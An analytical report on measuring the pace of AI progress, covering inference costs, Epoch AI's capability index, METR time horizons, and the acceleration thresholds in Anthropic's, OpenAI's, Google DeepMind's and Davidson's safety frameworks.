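The two trends are compatible because one is for the best available model and the other is for a fixed level of capability. Suppose next year's best model would cost 30 times as much to run as today's best at current prices. If the price of every level of capability falls tenfold by then, the new model will cost 30/10 = 3 times as much to run as today's best costs now, and today's level of performance will cost a tenth as much.

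Some progress on benchmarks therefore comes from spending more on each answer. Gundlach and colleagues found that GPQA Diamond scores improved about half as fast with the cost of the run held constant. The effect was smaller on mathematics and software problems. It also disappeared on GPQA Diamond among the seven models that had set a new record, but that sample is too small for a firm conclusion.

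The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the cost of longer reasoning will be a lasting burden, because developers pay it every time someone uses a model. In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agreed that these costs recur but pointed out that the cost of any given capability falls quickly. A new ability may be too expensive for most uses when it first appears but affordable a year or two later.

An alarm for the spread of a dangerous capability should therefore be based on its price, which determines how many people can afford it. The warning time depends heavily on how fast the price is expected to fall. A task that costs $1,000 today will cost $10 in 1.8 years if the price falls 13-fold a year, but in 4.2 years if it falls 3-fold a year.

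The best score available below a fixed cost is a better indicator of faster AI research, because a developer can't raise it just by letting a model reason for longer. The cost of running the best model helps estimate how many copies a company can afford to run.

### Scarce memory and chips in 2026

Hardware became more expensive in 2026. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year and that prices for one-year rentals of Nvidia's H100 chips had risen 40% since October 2025. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that the hourly rent for a newer Nvidia chip, the B200, rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks that spring. *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox* (Tunguz, 2026) reported that by August B200 rents had levelled off, but memory prices were still rising.

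List prices for the best models were rising too. Tunguz (2026) found in *The Unsustainable Subsidy* that flagship prices had fallen and then risen, and suspected that OpenAI had been selling its flagship below cost. Fortune (2026) described falling token prices at the cheaper end of the market in September and a growing split between frontier models and the "everyday" AI most businesses use.

The best evidence of a slowdown comes from Zhu's index, which rose by an estimated 5% between January and July 2026, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. If prices had fallen at 40% a year, they would have dropped about 26% over those seven months, which is outside the interval. Scarce hardware may be the reason, but Zhu did not test this. The index had also fallen in steps before, with half the total decline coming in February and September 2025, so it may just have gone seven months without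 a large drop.

Cost per task was still falling for some capabilities. GPT-5.6 Luna reached its very low cost on GPQA Diamond in mid-2026, and in September GPT-6.1 Sol came within a point of Astra's score at less than a quarter of the cost.

Higher chip rents don't necessarily raise the cost of an answer if each chip produces more answers. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, could generate 30 times as many tokens per second on frontier workloads as the previous generation had a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

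If providers' hardware costs doubled and they doubled their prices in response, the increase would cancel only about three months of decline where prices fall 13-fold a year, but almost 16 months where they fall 1.7-fold a year.

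## The reported slowdown and the measured speed-up of 2024 and 2025

In late 2024, press reports described a slowdown in AI progress, but Epoch AI later measured a speed-up over the same months. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes the irony that the faster trend began while people were saying pretraining had hit a wall. The reports compared the improvement from a larger model with the jump people remembered from the previous generation, while Epoch AI compared the recent rate of progress among the best models of every kind with the earlier rate.

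### GPT-4.5 and the jump people expected

In November 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Many users liked its writing, but critics found the gains small for a model whose input tokens cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o's.

The disappointed observers expected another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which had required far more training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.1 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 and roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, or 68 times as many. The GPT-4 estimate is uncertain, and the 90% interval for the increase is 26 to 142 times. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4.5, but Andrej Karpathy, who used to work there, put its training compute at about ten times GPT-4's.

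If capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, a tenfold increase in compute should produce about 55% of the gain from a 68-fold increase. Better training methods raise that share only slightly, to 61% if algorithmic efficiency triples every year. At that rate, effective compute grew about 1,450-fold in the 2.8 years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and 86-fold in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

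The scaling law for loss predicts an even smaller step. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss. With the best split between model size and amount of training text, the predicted loss is 1.99 at GPT-3's compute, 1.90 at GPT-4's and 1.87 at ten times GPT-4's. The second drop is less than a third of the first. Outsiders can't check this prediction because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's loss in a comparable form, but the model could have matched it exactly and still disappointed people.

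Epoch AI's capability index offers a rough check on the 55%. In a version from around the end of 2025, InstructGPT, a fine-tuned GPT-3, scores 104.6, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-4.5 scores 137.2. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is therefore 54% of the gain from InstructGPT to GPT-4. The close match is partly luck, because InstructGPT's score could lie anywhere from 80 to 112, which would put the share anywhere from a quarter to four-fifths. Still, the index provides no evidence that GPT-4.5 improved less than expected from its compute.

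GPT-4.5 also came out after several reasoning models that scored higher on the index: OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, DeepSeek's R1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been released three days earlier. Buyers comparing the available models had good reason to be disappointed with GPT-4.5, regardless of what the scaling law predicted.

The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years before about March 2026. If so, part of the slowdown came from a failure to carry out larger training runs, and the scaling law could still hold.

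### The April 2024 break in the index

To see whether progress had changed speed, Epoch AI extended its index back to December 2021. The analysis ran to December 2025 and included 149 models, 17 of which had set a new record. The researchers fitted two connected straight lines to those 17 scores, trying 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint where the lines met. The best fit was 8 April 2024. The top score rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

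Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured two lines, by a factor of 13.5 on AIC and 5.7 on BIC. When Epoch AI randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC. This is decent evidence of a speed-up, but 17 points are too few to estimate its size precisely, and the 90% interval for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1.

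The speed-up, which Epoch AI reported as a near doubling, was too small to set off an alarm designed to detect a doubling, like the one with a limit of 2 that Ho and colleagues tested.

Epoch AI links the speed-up to reasoning models, but the 90% interval for the breakpoint, March 2023 to August 2024, ends before OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The mismatch may be partly due to the method, which fits two lines that have to meet and so can't reproduce a sudden jump in scores. If reasoning models caused such a jump, the best fit may start the steeper line too early.

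### Eight curves tested on later scores

Progress could also have accelerated smoothly instead of following one line or two. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four indicators. One is the index itself. Another is based on METR's time horizon. METR measures a software task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The researchers used the horizon's logarithm because the horizon grows by repeated doubling. They built the third indicator from a group of mathematics benchmarks and the fourth from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools.

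The simplest option was a straight line, y = a + bt, where t is time. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a third allowed one line to bend at a breakpoint if the data justified it. The remaining five curved upwards at different rates. The most extreme was a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which reaches infinity at the date t₀.

A flexible curve can fit old data closely and still forecast badly, so the researchers fitted each curve to early scores only and used it to predict the later ones. They repeated this, adding one observation to the early data each time, until they ran out of scores. For the capability index, the first round used data up to June 2024.

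They ranked the curves by their root-mean-square error over the six months after each cut-off, a period they had chosen in advance. This measure gives large misses extra weight. A curve that misses one score by 1 point and another by 3 has an error of √((1² + 3²)/2), or about 2.2 points.

Progress had sped up on three of the four indicators. Across those three, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the upward curves predicted individual indicators nearly as well, so the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate. The broad result was the same under four ways of preparing the data, including one that prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

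WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration: a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect. The three indicators that did accelerate mostly measure programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, so developers can easily reward correct ones during training, and other abilities may have improved less.

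Testing on later data doesn't remove hindsight. By April 2026, the researchers knew that reasoning models had mattered, which gave them a reason to try separate lines. In June 2024, nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models because none were on sale. The test shows that the split describes the record well, but an alarm running in 2024 could not have used the split.

### A steady rate for each type of model

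Epoch AI fitted the two lines again using index scores from 1 September 2026. The line for the 13 reasoning models that had set records rises 14 points a year, while the line for other models, which covers ten records from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises 6. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate. On this account, the overall record rose faster because developers switched to reasoning models, and progress within each type did not speed up.

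GPT-4.5 looks very different against the two lines. It scores 137.6 in this version of the index.

| Baseline on 27 February 2025 | Predicted score | 90% interval | GPT-4.5's residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models | 135.6 | 130.3 to 140.4 | +2.1 |
| Reasoning models | 143.8 | 140.8 to 147.0 | −6.2 |

GPT-4.5 was slightly better than expected for a non-reasoning model, but fell below the reasoning line's interval. Its lead over the non-reasoning line is slightly understated, because GPT-4.5 is one of the ten models used to fit that line. A line fitted to the other nine predicts 134.9, which raises the residual to 2.7.

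However, the steady rate of 6 points a year depends heavily on GPT-4. In the year after GPT-4's release, the record rose by only 0.3 points, when Claude 3 Opus set a new one. Over the next year, it rose by 11.1 points among non-reasoning models alone. A line fitted to the nine models after GPT-4 rises 10.8 points a year, and reasoning models would be improving only about 1.3 times as fast as that.

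This suggests that part of the speed-up began before reasoning models existed, which would fit the April 2024 breakpoint. But starting the line at Claude 3 Opus leaves out the plateau before it, and GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. The data also can't show how later non-reasoning models would have scored, because Epoch AI treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

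The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed splitting the scores by company instead, in a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running collection of short posts. From this split, nostalgebraist attributes the 2024 break to OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no speed-up that year, but their rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025.

Epoch AI's scores broadly support the point about Anthropic, whose best score rose about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), and about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). If each company gets one such boost from large-scale reasoning training, the trend in the industry's best score can bend whenever a different company takes the lead. An analyst would then need to know which company set each record before treating a bend as a new speed-up.

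### Claude Fable 5.2 against the faster line

Once analysts adopt 14 points a year as the expected rate, the speed-up of 2024 no longer triggers the alarm, which can only detect faster progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The reasoning line, extended to that date, predicts 167.9. Fable 5.2 is about 6 points above that, at the upper edge of the 90% interval. If nothing had changed, about one record-setting model in twenty would score at least that high. The score would not trigger an alarm under the usual limit of 2 standard errors, which is stricter.

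The same score looks like a much larger jump against a slower baseline. Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record at 153.1 in November 2025, so the record rose 20.9 points in just under a year, or 21.5 points a year. The table starts from Gemini 3 Pro's score and applies each of the rates above.

| Baseline | Points a year | Predicted score for Fable 5.2 | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models | 6 | 158.9 | 3.6 |
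| All records before April 2024 | 8.3 | 161.2 | 2.6 |
| Reasoning models | 14 | 166.7 | 1.5 |
| All records after April 2024 | 15.5 | 168.1 | 1.4 |

An alarm with a limit of 2, meaning a doubling of the baseline rate, would go off under either of the older baselines but under neither of the newer ones. An older rate is the right baseline for judging whether AI is improving faster than in 2023, which it clearly is. The newer rates are right for detecting a further change, but they make the alarm harder to trigger, because progress now has to reach 28 points a year to count as a doubling. That is more than four times the non-reasoning rate.

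Detecting such a doubling would take months. If the rate of progress had doubled on 9 June 2026, the last date in the data behind the reasoning line, models exactly on the new path would have crossed the upper edge of the 90% interval in mid-November, five months later. Fable 5.2 is just where such a doubling would have put it, but one record in twenty would land that high by chance even without a doubling. Bogaart and colleagues describe Fable 5.2 as "just one data point".

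The scores have also changed. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166, about what the line predicts for mid-September, but its later score of 169 is more than 3 points above the line. Between the two scores, Epoch AI changed its statistical method, which shifted the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about a point on average. The reasoning line predates that change, so part of any recent residual may come from comparing new scores with an old line.

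A record score on the index also doesn't guarantee reliable work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the index's top two models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### METR's revised doubling time

METR's time-horizon trend has a similar baseline problem. METR's original analysis, published in March 2025, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but METR had few recent models to judge from.

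In January 2026, METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1, which uses a revised set of tasks. Over the whole period, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, or about seven months, although METR had to reuse the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time was about 4.3 months, roughly 20% faster than with the old tasks. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 if it doubles every seven months and 6.9 if it doubles every 4.3 months.

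The choice between those rates mattered for a forecast made in early 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher describes starting from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raising the forecast to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster. The 4.3-month doubling time would have given about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14 hours, already more than half of the forecast for December. That estimate was very uncertain, and Todd considers it only slightly above the recent trend.

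Even among the recent data, the future path is unclear. The analysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 results. Each curve describes how the ability of the best models changes with time, and ability is roughly the logarithm of the time horizon. A straight line therefore means a constant doubling time. The quadratic and power-law curves allow the doubling time to shrink, and the last curve levels off. All four fit about equally well, but they lead to very different forecasts:

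| Curve | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

These are average dates, and the intervals around them are wide. For the 125-year horizon, the straight line gives a 95% interval from June 2031 to October 2033, while the quadratic gives July 2028 to March 2032. The difference between the curves matters little for an alarm based on forecasts only a few months ahead, because they have barely separated by then. It matters much more for estimating how many years remain before a given capability arrives.

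In the comments, a reader who knows METR's data replied that a straight line or a power law that bends only slightly would probably fit best if the results went back to 2019. The analyst then added the older models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well, but all of them fitted poorly around 2024, where the slope visibly changes. The analyst had not tried a line with a breakpoint, which Epoch AI's comparison had included.

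The estimates for long tasks are also weak because METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. By February 2026, METR described even the expanded task set as nearly saturated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure. When the best models fail only a few tasks, a small change in their results can greatly change the estimated horizon.

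### Whether the two indicators confirm each other

Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon both sped up in 2024, but the two indicators are closely related, so neither is fully independent confirmation of the other. The breakpoint method used on the index puts the change in METR's time horizon in October 2024, with progress about 40% faster afterwards. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 8.3 points a year is a doubling every 7.2 months and 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months, which are almost exactly METR's long-run and recent figures.

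We would expect this agreement if both indicators measured the same real speed-up, but a shared measurement artifact could also produce it. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, often testing mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. They tend to separate models more sharply than older benchmarks do, and they favour the skills of reasoning models. The index can correct for this only if scores on every benchmark follow the S-shaped curve it assumes. If they don't, a change in the mix of benchmarks can change the slope of the trend.

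METR's task set also combines two kinds of task, short ones that are single steps of software work and longer ones that require many steps in a row. If a model's chance of completing each step rises from 99% to 99.5%, its success rate on one-step tasks hardly changes, but its success rate on 100-step tasks rises from 37% to 61%. Steady improvement can therefore look like a speed-up as models master the short tasks and move on to the long ones. The best models made this move at about the time of the 2024 break.

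WeirdML V2 fits this explanation, since it is a single benchmark and showed no acceleration. But it also fits Epoch AI's explanation that developers had not trained models for the benchmark's unusual conditions. WeirdML V2 has little data from before reasoning models, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

Some of the change is real rather than a measurement artifact. DeepSeek's R1 scored about twice as high as V3 on the same mathematics competition, although both came from the same base model. Changes in the mix of benchmarks don't affect that comparison, so it supports a real jump when developers added reasoning, at least in mathematics. The later rate of 14 points a year is less secure because it depends on how the index joins old benchmarks to new ones.

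Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to extrapolating time horizons from index scores. Naam compared the extrapolated horizons with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap doesn't disprove the 2024 speed-up, since benchmark tasks can be consistently easier than real work without changing the trend. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted, so the two may differ in growth rate as well as level.

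## Company safety thresholds set as multiples of past progress

The alarms described so far are research tools, but Anthropic and OpenAI have written similar ones into their safety policies. Each company lists capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, including the ability to speed up AI research. Both define the threshold for that ability partly as a multiple of an earlier rate of progress. If they have misjudged the earlier rate, the alarm will go off too early or too late.

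### Anthropic's 1,000-fold threshold

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024, AI would count as dramatically accelerating progress if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew, or was projected to grow, as much in one year as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic put the average at about 35-fold a year. Two such years give 35² = 1,225-fold growth, which the company rounded to about 1,000-fold.

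The 35 is the product of three yearly factors:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 = 35.3

The first is growth in the compute used to train frontier models, the second is the gain from better algorithms, and the third is the gain from post-training. Anthropic took the first two from Epoch AI's work, and the 2.8 figure corresponds to the halving every eight months. Anthropic labelled the third an "informal estimate" and gave no source.

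Growth compounds, so doubling the rate squares each annual growth factor. The informal estimate therefore multiplies the threshold by nine, which would otherwise be about 138-fold. Anthropic also wrote in the same policy that it had no metric for the effect of better fine-tuning and prompting, so it tracked these improvements by time. It planned a full round of tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of such improvements had built up.

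At first, Anthropic could rule out the threshold without measuring yearly growth, by showing that a model was unable to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025, the company made dramatic acceleration a separate level called AI R&D-5, but kept the 35-fold estimate and the 1,000-fold threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires a model that reaches this level to have at least enough security to stop state-level attackers from stealing it.

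### When the alarm would go off late or early

If effective compute grows by a factor G in one year, and the true past rate was r a year, the growth is worth

ln(G) / ln(r)

years of past progress. The table applies this to growth of 1,225-fold, the unrounded threshold.

| Assumption about the past | Past yearly rate | 1,225-fold growth equals | Growth that would really be a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
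| No post-training factor | 11.8-fold | 2.9 past years | 138-fold |
| Anthropic's three factors | 35-fold | 2.0 past years | 1,225-fold |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 126-fold | 1.5 past years | About 16,000-fold |

In the first case, progress could run at 2.8 times its old speed without triggering the alarm, while in the last, a speed-up of about 50% would trigger it. Rounding the threshold down to 1,000-fold makes the alarm slightly more sensitive in every case, but the largest change is from 2.9 years of past progress to 2.8.

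The 126-fold rate is probably too high. Anson Ho's guess of tenfold a year already includes post-training, so multiplying it by another 3 counts some gains twice. Multiplying his figure by growth in compute alone gives 42-fold a year, and 1,225-fold growth would then equal 1.9 years of past progress. Anthropic's total may therefore be about right even if its individual factors are not. If the factors for compute and post-training are correct, the original 95% interval for algorithmic progress, 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year, gives a total of 23-fold to 79-fold a year. The threshold would then equal 2.3 years of past progress at the lower rate and 1.6 at the higher.

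The numerical test also did not distinguish between causes of growth in effective compute. The record score on Epoch AI's capability index rose 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. The index only goes back to December 2021, but if 8.3 is taken as the average for Anthropic's reference period, the threshold is twice that rate, or 16.6 points a year. The industry's later rate was about 7% below this threshold, and Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, not to AI taking over research.

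### How Anthropic reworded the threshold

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and has changed the acceleration threshold twice since.

| Version | In force from | What has to double | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 | Growth in effective compute | The average rate of 2018–2024, put at 35-fold a year |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | "AI progress" | 2018–2024 |
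| 3.1 to 3.3 | April 2026 | Progress in aggregate AI capabilities | The rate expected without significant AI contributions |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Progress in aggregate AI capabilities | That expected rate, and also the fastest extended rate seen without significant AI contributions |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the numbers. A model would reach the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic explained in April that readers had noticed this could mean AI doubling either the rate at which capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers.

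Researchers' output can grow much more than the rate of progress, because research also needs computing power for experiments. As an illustration, suppose the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of researchers' output times the square root of compute. With compute fixed, doubling researchers' output speeds up progress only about 1.4-fold, and output would have to quadruple for progress to double. A threshold set at double the output would therefore be reached much earlier than one set at double the rate of progress.

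Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* bases the threshold on a doubling in the rate of capability progress. Automated research, rather than more staff or compute, must be a plausible explanation for a substantial part of that doubling. A model can also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

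Another problem with the new comparison is that the threshold can be met without any acceleration, because the rate of progress expected without AI may fall as research gets harder. In an invented example, a capabilities index rose by 10 points a year before AI helped with research. It would now rise by only 5 points a year without AI, but with AI it still rises by 10. Progress is twice the rate expected without AI, so the threshold in version 3.1 is met, although the index is rising no faster than before.

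Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, excludes this case. Progress has to be double the expected rate and also double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. In the example, that means 20 points a year. Anthropic argues that if AI is only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, the trend may well continue without accelerating. The company wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. It admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

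The change makes false alarms less likely, but AI could now be responsible for half of all progress without meeting the acceleration test. If the other causes of the slowdown later faded, progress could speed up quickly with little warning. Anthropic also has to decide when AI's contributions became significant, since later periods can't be used as the baseline.

Version 3.4 illustrates a doubled rate of progress with a baseline in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year. Combined growth is then ninefold a year, and doubling the rate would make it about 81-fold. Against the 2024 estimate of 35-fold a year, 81-fold growth equals only 1.2 years of progress at the average rate. Although this is only an example, it shows how much the numbers depend on what an analyst includes.

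The policy has no early-warning threshold for acceleration, though Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards. Version 3.4 was still the newest on the company's website in mid-November 2026. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic judged in August that it had not reached the threshold, but was less confident of this than before.

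### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect, relative to how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI requires stronger security for models at this level.

The Critical level can be met in either of two ways. The first, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The second, a lagging indicator, is a generational improvement (such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3) in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

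A fivefold speed-up would be extreme. Anthropic estimates 35-fold growth in a normal year, so five years' growth in one would be 35⁵, or about 50 million-fold. Using 2024 as the baseline raises the threshold further, because progress was already speeding up that year. Five times the index's rate after April 2024 is about 78 points a year, almost five times the 16.6 points calculated above for Anthropic's old threshold.

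OpenAI attaches a stronger consequence to its threshold than Anthropic does. At the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic lists security, monitoring and alignment work that it plans to complete, and whether it would delay depends partly on what competitors are doing. OpenAI's promise to stop gives it more reason to avoid false alarms, which may help explain its higher multiple.

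OpenAI was still using the framework in 2026. In May, it called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), and it later used the framework's High and Critical levels to judge the hacking ability of models newer than GPT-5.6 Sol. But in August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version, so the 2025 wording may change.

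### Google DeepMind's wording

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework described the risk more generally, as models that could accelerate AI progress "to potentially destabilizing levels". This description gives no multiple or reference period, so an outsider could not use it to calculate when to raise an alarm. However, a revised estimate of past progress would not make it wrong.

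Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. It keeps critical capability levels for machine-learning research, in a section that now also covers misalignment. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the update as an improvement overall but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

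### Davidson's proposal

Tom Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, suggests treating AI as very dangerous if it could triple a company's pace of software progress compared with 2020–2023. This measure excludes growth in computing power. For example, if the compute needed to train a model of fixed capability used to halve every 12 months, the danger level would be a halving every 4 months. Over a year, the compute needed would then fall eightfold instead of twofold.

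Davidson sets a first warning sign below that level, at three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, if AI is plausibly the cause. With the same 12-month baseline, this means an eightfold saving in 18 months. Requiring three years' worth of progress makes it harder for one lucky discovery to trigger the alarm. If AI is very likely the cause, one year's worth of progress in six months would be enough.

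Progress might also accelerate too suddenly for this to work. The second warning sign is therefore that AI can do many research tasks on its own, which a company could test with perhaps ten tasks. Either sign would require a pause unless the company already had strong protections, including security against state attackers and outside approval of major decisions.

Because the threshold leaves out compute, a large purchase of chips would not trigger the alarm directly. The calculation still depends on the past halving time. Suppose a company assumes 12 months when the true figure was 8. It would count an eightfold saving, which is three halvings, as 36 months of past progress when it was actually 24. The alarm would then go off when progress was only a third faster than before.

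Davidson describes the proposal as a rough research note, and it doesn't bind any company.

### How much progress passes before an alarm

The LessWrong forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (2026) argues that OpenAI's lagging indicator would trigger far too late. If "several months" means six, the company would make roughly three years' worth of progress before it had to stop. Six months at exactly five times the normal speed gives 2.5 years of progress, and any speed-up on the way to fivefold adds to that. The total would be higher still if AI kept accelerating after that point, as the post predicts.

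The table compares the thresholds on the assumption that progress jumps straight to the required speed and then stays there.

| Threshold | Time at the faster speed | Past progress covered | Progress beyond the normal amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024–2025 | 12 months | 2 years | 1 year |
| Davidson, AI plausibly the cause | 18 months | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| Davidson, AI very likely the cause | 6 months | 1 year | 6 months |
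| OpenAI, if "several months" means six | 6 months | 2.5 years | 2 years |

AI progress could reach OpenAI's threshold sooner than Anthropic's in calendar time, but only after twice as much extra progress. A lasting threefold or fourfold speed-up would never reach OpenAI's threshold.

Projections can shorten the delay. Since 2024, Anthropic's thresholds have covered expected as well as observed acceleration, so the company could act before a full year had passed. OpenAI has its leading indicator and the earlier High level. The LessWrong post dismisses the leading indicator because an AI that outperforms the best human researchers would already be too advanced to serve as an early warning. That objection seems fair, but it applies less to the High level, which is meant to prompt security work beforehand.

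### Units that are hard to measure

The post's other main criticism is that nobody could check whether progress had reached the threshold. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to decide that two improvements are equivalent, or say how long "several months" is. Companies also choose when to release models and what to call them, so release dates are a poor measure of a generation.

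Algorithmic efficiency has a clearer unit, but its past rate is uncertain. The next table compares an exactly measured halving time with the two published intervals for the past average, 4.5 to 14.3 months and the later 2 to 22 months.

| Halving time now | Speed-up if the past average was 8 months | Range with the original interval | Range with the later interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2-fold | 1.1 to 3.6 | 0.5 to 5.5 |
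| 1.6 months | 5-fold | 2.8 to 8.9 | 1.3 to 14 |

An apparent doubling in the rate of progress could be almost no change under the original interval and a slowdown under the later one. An apparent fivefold speed-up is a real acceleration under both, although its size remains uncertain. OpenAI's higher threshold is therefore easier to distinguish from baseline errors than Anthropic's lower one, which gives an earlier but less reliable warning.

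Companies may fall back on other evidence when they can't measure the rate of progress well. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest probability they could choose was "below 50%". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate.

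METR also pointed out that ruling out full automation does not rule out dramatic acceleration, since AI could write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while humans still chose the direction of research. Among other things, it recommended tracking both algorithmic efficiency over time and how much is spent on the various inputs to research. Those measurements would be more directly relevant to a threshold defined by the rate of progress.

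Outside review might make companies' judgements more credible. According to the LessWrong post, self-improvement was the only tracked risk in OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5 that no outside organisation had evaluated. Anthropic requires external review when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a model that meets its automated-research threshold. But Anthropic decides whether a model meets that threshold, so it could mistakenly exempt a model from required review. The trust that oversees Anthropic can request a review in other cases.

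### Relative and fixed thresholds

The main argument for a relative threshold is that it doesn't need an absolute scale of capability. If an index gains g points this year and gained h points in an average past year, this year's progress is worth g/h past years. The conversion from index points to effective compute, which made the efficiency estimates so uncertain, cancels out, and so do the figures of 35 and 1,000. Anthropic therefore lost little precision by removing those figures. The errors calculated earlier arise when someone measures new progress one way and compares it with a limit derived another way, for example by leaving post-training out of the new measurement but keeping the 1,000-fold threshold. The ratio still requires that a point on the index mean the same thing throughout and that the past years be chosen appropriately.

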